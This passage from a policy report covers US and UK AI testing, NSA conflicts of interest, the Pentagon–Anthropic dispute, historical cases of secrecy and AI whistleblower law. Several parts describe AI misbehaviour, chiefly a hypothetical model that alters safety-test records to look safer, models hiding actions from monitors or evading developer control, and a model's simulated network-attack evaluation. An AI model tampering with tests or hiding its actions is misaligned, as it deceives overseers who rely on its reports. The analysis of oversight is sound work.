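- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices
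- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office

The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Two lines of work are public. One is outreach to consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The other is finding ways to use existing laws to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Ashley Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. For example, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a laboratory that lied to customers about its safety tests, but would find it harder to act against one that released a dangerous model after telling the truth about it.

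The force is due to report around 1 February 2027. Its report is separate from one on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

Judging by its known work, the force is less of an intelligence operation than Clayton's title suggests. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission before and became intelligence chief only in 2026, and two of the four named members run civilian agencies. There is no public sign that the force tests models or has placed anyone in a laboratory.

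Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice nonetheless sees a pattern in the choice of Clayton and Michael. He told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to be handled with discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place on the force partly addresses his concern about consumers. Toh's complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because the administration had already kept its testing framework confidential for two months when it set up the force.

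### What Britain publishes

The example of the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a testing body can work closely with the security services and still publish its findings. The institute belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Like CAISI, it gets early access through voluntary agreements, including one with Microsoft.

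In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that this attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

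Because there were only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, assuming the model's chance of success is fixed. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to remove the intruder, so the institute could not say that Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. The scores and these limits were both public. A hospital's security chief could use them to decide how urgently to repair old software, and the scores did not show attackers how to carry out an attack.

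| Arrangement | What officials examine | Who sees the results | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements | National-security risks, often without guardrails | Officials and the developer; the public no longer does | None |
| The June order's scheme | Hacking ability, against a classified threshold | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None |
| UK institute's agreements | Hacking, safeguards and other serious risks | Officials and the developer; the public sees selected results | None |
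| US export controls | Whatever officials think relevant | Officials; in June, Anthropic received few details | The Commerce Department can bar foreign access |

The British institute chooses what to publish and may hold back its most worrying findings, so its reports are not a full record either. It is not an intelligence agency, so its openness does not show that GCHQ would publish if it did the testing alone. But its example undermines the argument that a state must choose between using secret expertise and informing the public. It also has far more money than CAISSI, which helps.

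### When the tester is also a customer

The NSA has its own uses for the models it tests. Its cybersecurity chief said in September that AI would help analysts search huge collections of data and finish tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, has also set up a joint task force to get commercial models onto their most secret networks. The NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the task force's technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Rudd also decides which models are covered under the June order.

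This could distort the testing even if everyone involved is honest. The ability that makes a model dangerous in a criminal's hands also makes it valuable to the NSA. An agency that discovers a model is very good at breaking into firewalls has a reason to warn the firewalls' makers, but also a reason to start using the model before they repair anything.

The testing window makes the problem worse, because the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before banks, software companies and other trusted partners receive it. During that time, NSA staff could in principle use the model to look for flaws that would let them into foreign networks, while companies that would want to fix the same flaws wait for access. The White House says access must come with "appropriate" restrictions on use, which could forbid this. But the restrictions are part of the confidential framework, so the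 public can't check whether they forbid it. There is no evidence that the NSA has used a test model for spying.

Under the same order, the Treasury must consult the NSA, among others, in forming a clearinghouse to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate fixes. The NSA has had to decide before whether to help fix a flaw or exploit it. For years it kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. Someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. The following month, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that had not updated their computers. The US government has a formal process, involving several agencies, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, but most of the decisions are secret.

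Being a customer can also make an agency a better tester. The NSA has good reason to check whether a model falsifies its work, because it suffers directly if that happens on a classified network. It also knows more about state hacking than CAISI does. The NSA could keep these advantages and reduce its conflict of interest by giving the testing to people who have no part in hacking operations, and by sending their results to CISA and the NSA's director at the same time.

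### The government as an angry customer

A government that buys AI can also punish a laboratory by refusing to buy from it or by making others refuse. In March 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the Pentagon and the company failed to renegotiate a contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

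The designation is much worse than losing a contract. The laws behind it are meant to stop a hostile party from sabotaging or spying on government systems through the products the government buys. They allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from Pentagon systems and from work that contractors do for the Pentagon. A company that sells aircraft parts to the Air Force and software to the public would have to think carefully before using Claude for anything connected to its military business.

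The government argued that elected leaders and commanders, bound by law, should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto over operations. It said it had no plans for the uses that Anthropic feared. In court it added that a company that disagreed with a military operation might alter or disable its model while soldiers depended on it. The White House's June memorandum, which tells agencies to make sure that no company can do this, reflects the same worry.

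The first argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for a designation meant for saboteurs. By early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them, according to Reuters. The second argument fits the designation better, but the government needed to show that Anthropic might really interfere with a model in use, and openly asking for limits in a contract is not typical of a saboteur.

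Two federal courts reached different results in the spring:

- **San Francisco, 26 March.** Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, along with Trump's instruction that agencies stop using Anthropic's products. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also observed that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude.
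- **Washington, 8 April.** A federal appeals court refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law. The judges thought that Anthropic's losses would be mainly financial, and that these weighed less than the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

Neither ruling finally decided whether the designations were lawful. Together they left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to sell to other agencies. Ghaffary and Eastland reported that the company was still suing at the end of June.

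The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly kept using Mythos and had Anthropic's engineers on site. This exemption fits better with a dispute over who sets the terms of use than with a fear of sabotage. Supporters of the designation could reply that the agency needed the model too much to give it up at once, but it is hard to believe that officials thought Anthropic likely to sabotage their systems while they let it help with some of the most sensitive ones.

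Michael now sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which will consider how to make laboratories behave responsibly. He previously led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and spent months opposing the company's attempt to limit what the military could do with its model.

The dispute also affects how voluntary "voluntary" testing is. Anthropic promised the Commerce Department early access to its models in June, while its best products were under an export ban, its case against the Pentagon was unresolved and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had let the government test its models since 2024, so it might well have made the promise anyway. But a laboratory that wants to refuse in future will have to consider that the government can cut off its foreign users with a letter and exclude it from military work with a designation.

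## Does secrecy harm safety research?

A government tester may find a fault in a model but not be allowed to describe it to the researchers who could explain it. Secrecy can cause the same problem between two teams in one company. Suppose the training team knows that a program that scores the model's answers had a bug for a week, and the monitoring team knows that the model has started to hide some of its actions. Each fact looks minor alone, but someone who knew both would suspect that the bug had taught the model to hide those actions.

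Suppose a laboratory has 12 teams, and two of them each hold one of two facts that safety researchers need to connect. Any of 66 pairs of teams could hold those facts. If a need-to-know rule lets each team share its work with only one partner team, six pairs are in contact, so the chance that the two teams holding the facts are in contact is 6 in 66, or about 9 per cent. The rule also protects the laboratory, because a spy in one team learns the work of two teams instead of twelve. A coordinator who hears from every team could connect the facts, but she would need to understand all the work, and she would be a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

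Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating an experiment. This matters because a laboratory that checks its own result often reuses the same code and assumptions, and so repeats the same mistake. But secrecy stops effective instructions for defeating a model's safeguards from spreading.

It is hard to work out from first principles how these effects balance in a real institution. Older technologies provide some evidence, because closed institutions have been running reactors, bomb projects and code-making for more than eighty years.

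### Chernobyl

The standard example against secrecy is the explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, supports only part of the popular account, in which officials knew that the reactor had a fatal flaw and hid it from the operators.

The flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. Below the absorbing part of most rods hung a length of graphite. When operators pulled such a rod all the way out, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel under the graphite. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up at first. If nearly all the rods were out, an emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power for several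 seconds before reducing it.

Engineers measured the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief design engineer then told the other plants with reactors of this type. He promised design changes but did not make them, and nobody imposed the limits he had proposed on pulling rods fully out. According to the IAEA, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The warning did reach people outside the design office, but they failed to act on it. That failure is different from secrecy and can also happen in a completely open organisation.

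An earlier accident supports the charge of secrecy much better. In November 1975 a reactor of the same type at the Leningrad plant went out of control during a restart and damaged its fuel. The plant belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl would belong to the Energy Ministry. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, describe how the weapons ministry barred Energy Ministry officials preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl from taking part in the inquiry or reading its findings. A trainee from Chernobyl, Vitaly Borets, went to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to share the shift log with people from the Energy Ministry.

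Some of the lessons did reach other plants as rules. After the inquiry, operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. The IAEA found that Chernobyl's operators thought this minimum was meant to help them spread power evenly. They did not know that the reactor became far less stable below it, and they were under the minimum on the night of the accident. An operator who doesn't know the reason for a limit is more likely to break it when a test is running late.

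Yusov and colleagues rely mostly on memoirs, and the inquiry's conclusions are still unpublished. But the IAEA had already concluded that Chernobyl's staff did not know what had happened in the Leningrad accident or why, and it blamed poor exchange of information between the organisations running the plants.

The KGB knew more about the dangers at Chernobyl than many engineers did. A document from its archives, dated 10 September 1982, describes an accident at the plant the day before, and the authorities classified the information (Wilson Center, 1982). In another document, a KGB department chief called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous plants because it was practically impossible to add a protective shell to their reactors. Security officers can recognise an industrial danger, but their warning does little to help the plant's operators if it goes only to the officers' own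 superiors.

Secrecy continued after the explosion. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) documents that on 3 July 1986 the head of the Soviet investigation told the Politburo, the country's top leadership, that the design of this type of reactor made it "potentially dangerous". Seven weeks later, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an improbable series of violations. They did not mention the fault in the rods, and the IAEA's advisers found their account plausible.

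Foreign analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge from the data the Soviet experts had supplied. Some had difficulty matching it, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders with incomplete data had found a fault that the insiders had left out, which is strong evidence for the value of replication.

The comparison with AI has limits. The Soviet industry also had a weak regulator and managers under heavy pressure to produce electricity, and either could have led to disaster without any secrecy. American laboratories, unlike the Soviet industry, face competitors, journalists and courts. Still, the Leningrad pattern could easily recur in one of them. If a cleared team found that a model misbehaved with a particular tool but could only tell colleagues to avoid the tool, those colleagues would not know the reason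 for the rule, just as Chernobyl's operators did not know the reason for theirs.

### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor designs are largely classified, yet the Navy says it has had no reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, put to sea in 1955. This record is evidence against concluding from Chernobyl that secret organisations can't run dangerous technology safely.

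The office in charge, Naval Reactors, belongs jointly to the Navy and the Energy Department. NASA studied the Navy's methods in detail, and its *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) covers visits to Naval Reactors that looked at safety policies, accountability and controls. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003 also held up Naval Reactors as an example. The office's managers encouraged minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, they had to look for objections themselves. The office had also taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger.

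Naval Reactors stations its own field representatives at shipyards, laboratories and contractors' sites, and they report to headquarters instead of to the local manager. Its *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026) lists them among the programme's safety personnel. This is probably the existing American arrangement closest to permanently embedding government staff in a frontier laboratory.

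But the representatives are there to make sure the reactors are safe. They work for an organisation that is responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal and that would take the blame for an accident. An NSA officer at a laboratory would have a different job, such as keeping out spies or learning what a model can do. The naval example therefore supports putting cleared government safety engineers into laboratories, but it gives no particular support for putting intelligence officers there.

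The Navy's secrecy about its reactors is also only partial. Thousands of cleared people understand them, and the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new designs. The basic physics is in textbooks. Reactors change slowly, so lessons from one ship usually apply to the next, and a faulty reactor cannot detect an inspection and change its behavior. Researchers studying frontier models have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all.

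Outsiders should also be a little careful with the safety record, because they can't examine the near misses. A large release of radiation would be hard to hide, since Swedish experts detected Chernobyl's from about 900 miles away. Smaller failures would be easier to hide, and the phrase "reactor accident" can exclude deaths that a reactor contributed to. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. In the Navy's leading explanation, a water leak led to an automatic reactor shutdown, which left the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. The reactor did not melt or leak, but in that explanation its shutdown contributed to the deaths.

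### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

People who want a "Manhattan Project for AI" are usually thinking of the original project's secrecy. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, as divided into separate working groups whose members could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

That description suits the project as a whole better than it suits the scientists at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, wanted information strictly compartmentalized everywhere. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff from different groups heard about each other's problems. Groves disliked it but let it continue. The laboratory kept very strict secrecy toward outsiders while letting its scientists talk fairly freely with each other.

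At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers separated uranium for the bomb, information was compartmented more tightly, which nearly caused a disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the plant's staff did not know what made the material dangerous. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw them storing uranium solution in a way that could start a chain reaction once the uranium was more enriched. The army was at first unwilling to let anyone explain why. Feynman eventually went there and told the engineers how neutrons behave, and in particular that water makes a chain reaction easier to start, and they redesigned the plant.

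Feynman told this story decades later and may have embellished it, but nobody disputes the physics. The case shows more clearly than Chernobyl how compartmentalizing information can create danger. The army withheld a fact that people needed to avoid a fatal accident, and a visitor who knew it saw the problem at once.

Free discussion did not make Los Alamos safe, however. In May 1946, Louis Slotin demonstrated an experiment there in which he used a screwdriver to hold apart two pieces of metal around a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Another physicist had already died after an accident with the same core. Colleagues had warned Slotin about his method, and everyone in the room understood the risk, but nobody had stopped him.

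The laboratory's outer security also failed to keep its secrets in. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. His own job would have taught him a great deal even without the colloquium, so it is hard to say how much information stricter compartments would have protected.

A laboratory could copy Oppenheimer's arrangement by guarding its boundary closely and letting researchers inside talk across teams. It would get less protection than he did, because his staff lived in a closed town and the army read their mail. AI researchers go home to San Francisco every evening and may work for a competitor next year.

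### The NSA and the cryptographers

The closest precedent for an intelligence agency meeting an open research field is the NSA's encounter with academic cryptography. Until the 1970s, the government did almost all American work on strong codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. In *Keeping Secrets*, Corrigan-Gibbs quotes Hellman recalling that other researchers were "ecstatic" and the NSA "apoplectic".

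In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about a coming conference at which Hellman's group was to present. He warned that the talks might expose the speakers and the society to prosecution under arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society held the conference anyway, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action.

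*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress the research and that a Senate committee found that Meyer, an agency employee, had acted on his own initiative. The students could not have known this at the time, and his letter alone was enough to change who spoke.

The government's own orders were more forceful. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't tell him why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After public protests, officials lifted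 Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA explained that the dangers in the Seattle case were "less severe than originally perceived".

Funding gave the NSA another means of control. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said it would disregard unexplained objections. In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system. It suggested that they ask the NSA for funding, which would have made them financially dependent on the agency that wanted their results kept quiet.

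The NSF funded both men anyway. Adleman's grant, awarded in December 1980, required him to withhold any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT, Rivest's employer, objected to the wording, and his grant came only in September 1981, more than a year after the NSA's letter.

By then a nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, was looking for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Instead, it proposed a system in which authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objections as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-person committee for a second opinion. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because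 he feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

About 46 papers had gone through the process by 1982. The NSA raised concerns about two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get past it.

The visible harm was therefore modest: some months under secrecy orders, a delayed grant, legal anxiety and a few altered papers. This doesn't include the students who chose another subject, whom nobody can count. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that pursuing security through secrecy would chill science and eventually weaken the United States, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

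Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle had published an encryption system based on a mathematical puzzle about packing a knapsack. Because it was public, Adi Shamir, another inventor of RSA, was able to break it in 1982, before many people depended on it. The NSA also made mistakes. In 1994 Matt Blaze, of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the government's built-in access to an encryption system that the agency had designed.

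But the NSA's secret knowledge sometimes made the public safer. In the 1970s the agency helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard, a code for civilian use, and asked the company not to explain some of the design choices. Academics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics discovered a method of attack and found that the designers had strengthened the code against it more than a decade before. The NSA had lost a good deal of trust through its secrecy, even though its work on this point was honest.

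### The 1985 directive

The wider argument about science and secrecy ended in September 1985 with a presidential directive, NSDD-189. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive was titled, made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency had to classify it, and was supposed to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. It could restrict unclassified fundamental research only where a statute allowed it.

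*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an article in Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone that scientists had fought hard for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more suspicious and pointed out a loophole. The policy still lasted, and the Defense Department later reaffirmed it in a memorandum that appears in the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

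The directive gives frontier laboratories very little protection. It covers federally funded research whose results scientists ordinarily share, and it expressly excludes proprietary research and product development. It would normally protect a professor with a federal grant to study why models deceive people, but not an OpenAI employee studying the same question in an unreleased model. The exception for statutes also matters, because the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

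Prepublication review would also be hard to copy in AI research. Wallerstein points out that cryptography had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. NeurIPS, a single AI conference, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Even if the NSA could read them all, it has no special expertise in most of their subjects. A scheme limited to papers on, say, using models to break into networks would be closer to the original.

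Cryptographers such as Hellman could also do their research with paper, a computer and clever students, whereas outside researchers who want to study the most capable AI models need a company's permission to see the training records. A laboratory can therefore prevent replication without any government order.

### What AI laboratories still publish

The evidence on whether laboratories have become more secretive about safety is mixed. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and imposed a six-month wait on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company had reportedly also held back a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. DeepMind replied that it routinely published papers on security vulnerabilities and did not block them.

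Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had different questions in 2025 and added companies that disclose little. Because the index measures openness about matters such as training data and computing power, a company could publish excellent safety research and still score badly.

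In the same period, companies published a good deal about how their models misbehave. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies and released the results. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a joint paper warning that developers could lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI described failures in an unreleased model and let METR publish an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack.

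On this evidence, laboratories have become more guarded about how they build models, but it is unclear whether they publish less about safety. Counting papers would not settle the question, because the count would leave out results that companies suppress. The clearest decline is in government, where the Commerce Department's testing centre stopped publishing its research in 2026.

Publishing research also doesn't help colleagues who can't talk to each other about their work. OpenAI and Meta have already divided their offices, and one account suggests how strict such rules can be. A former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recalled that staff were not supposed to ask what their colleagues were working on. An executive was meant to connect people with similar projects. Others replied that it is normal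 to compartmentalise work wherever secrets matter. The account is one person's memory of a small organisation, and it doesn't establish that the institute missed any discoveries because of the rule.

A laboratory may not need to go nearly so far. Most employees do not need to read the model weights. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on securing them, told AI Frontiers that even the highest security level would impose its strictest rules only on small groups working directly with the most advanced models.

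Safety researchers who study a model's internal workings need access to its weights, or at least to the calculations it performs, so the strictest secrecy rules would apply to them. A laboratory that wanted to protect both its weights and its safety work would have to restrict copying the weights more tightly than discussing the research. The NSA adopted a rule of roughly this kind after Edward Snowden, one of its contractors, leaked a huge number of its documents in 2013. It required two authorised people to approve any high-risk task. A laboratory could require two people to approve any transfer of weights out of a secure system and still let the researchers inside tell colleagues what they had found.

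## Can a cleared employee still report a danger?

An engineer at a California laboratory is testing whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. She discovers that the model altered the test records to make itself look safer. Her managers accept the finding but still plan to deploy the model in 14 days.

Whom she may warn depends mostly on whether the facts are classified, and much less on whether she has a clearance.

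| Recipient | No clearance | Clearance, unclassified facts | Classified facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her managers | Yes | Yes | Only those with a clearance and a need to know |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| An inspector general, a government department's internal watchdog | Yes, but seldom useful | Yes | Yes |
| Congress | Yes, with patchy protection | Yes, with more protection at a defence contractor | The intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general |
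| An evaluator such as METR | If the company's rules allow it | If the company's rules allow it | No, unless the government has cleared the evaluator for that information |
| The EU's AI Office | It accepts reports, but Californian law doesn't protect them | The same | No |
| A journalist | No legal protection | No legal protection, and her clearance is at risk | A crime |

### No clearance

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 2026. Its whistleblower rules (reproduced on FindLaw) protect employees who report a danger or a breach of the Act.

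The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which FindLaw's text defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must contribute in a listed way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe all this, but she can't learn from the altered records how many people the model might hurt.

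Only a "covered employee" can use this route, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer almost certainly qualifies, but a programmer on another team who noticed the same records might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

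She may find it easier to report a breach of the law, which California's general whistleblower statute allows any employee to do. Under SB 53, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke the deception. That exception doesn't apply to the engineer's finding, because she was testing the model's knowledge of biology. It would apply if the company had set up the test to see whether the model would tamper with records.

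Her managers plan to launch on day 14, a day before the company's deadline to report the incident. The deadline is 24 hours only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. She has a better case before launch if the company is breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow. If the company claims at launch that the tests went well, that could be an unlawful false statement.

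The employee can report the danger to a manager, another covered employee with authority to investigate, the attorney general or "a federal authority", which presumably includes CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report isn't shown it.

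If the company fires an employee who reported a danger, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the rest of the law weaker. California can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is very little for a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and the emergency office lacks clear power to make a company change its plans. The launch could therefore go ahead even if the engineer does everything correctly. The law also leaves out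 contractors and outside evaluators, although laboratories use both for safety testing.

She may not know whether the law covers her employer. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and in January 2026 the institute could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California was still deciding in November how to put the law into practice, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

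SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists. An employee who tells one about an unclassified danger does not normally commit a crime, but the company could fire her and sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Federal trade-secrets law protects people who disclose secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer in order to report suspected lawbreaking, but it does not protect disclosures to the press.

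Evaluators aren't on the list either, so her freedom to talk to them depends on her employer. At Anthropic she could probably tell METR, because the company encourages staff to share information with METR's team. At OpenAI she would have to be one of the employees the company has approved to speak freely with Apollo.

### Telling Brussels

The EU's AI Office accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco can use the inbox if the company offers its model in the EU.

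Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers. But AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, says the protection applies only to people with a contract under EU law. An engineer employed in Dublin could therefore be protected, but a colleague in San Francisco would have to rely on the AI Office to keep their name secret. Some member states may also be slow to implement the protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

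The directive protects disclosures to journalists more broadly than SB 53 does. The Dublin engineer may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have failed to act in time. She may also go public at once if she has good reason to believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

The AI Office can also do more with a report than California can. It gained enforcement powers on the same day in August and can now restrict or recall a model. But WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Whistleblowers can expect feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, so an employee who reports a danger two weeks before a launch may not hear back until after the model is released.

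### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill, fits the engineer's case almost exactly. It would protect someone who reports a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, with no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe first. It gives the example of an employee who foresaw OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect her.

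The bill would cover former employees and independent contractors. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a manager able to fix the problem. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

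Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers trying to add chip export restrictions to it.

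### A clearance, but unclassified facts

Suppose the same engineer has a clearance because she spends one day a week on a government contract. She found the altered records in the company's commercial tests, so they aren't classified. She keeps all the rights described above, and the government's standard nondisclosure agreement contains a statement that it does not override whistleblower laws.

A cleared employee of a defence contractor may have more protection than an uncleared employee of a purely commercial company. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to members of Congress, an inspector general or the official overseeing the contract, among others. But the law excludes disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies, so it might protect an OpenAI engineer on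 a Pentagon logistics project but probably not an Anthropic engineer who reports on her work at the NSA.

Her clearance also gives her more to lose. SB 53 binds the developer but not the government. The company could respond to her report by telling the agency that she has become unreliable, and the agency might then suspend her clearance. If the company fired her because she could no longer do the classified part of her job, it would have an apparently legitimate reason to give the judge. She could argue that the company's message to the agency was itself retaliation, but courts would be very reluctant to question the agency's decision.

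She may also be unsure what is classified. If she also saw the model tamper with records on a classified network, a careful reader might infer this from her report on the commercial version. She can ask an authorised official what she may reveal, but the official may work for the agency that wants the model. If she has to submit her account for prepublication review, she may not get an answer until well after the launch.

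SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it probably does not cover a warning about what the NSA will do with the model. It may still cover a warning that the public version could escape control.

### Classified facts

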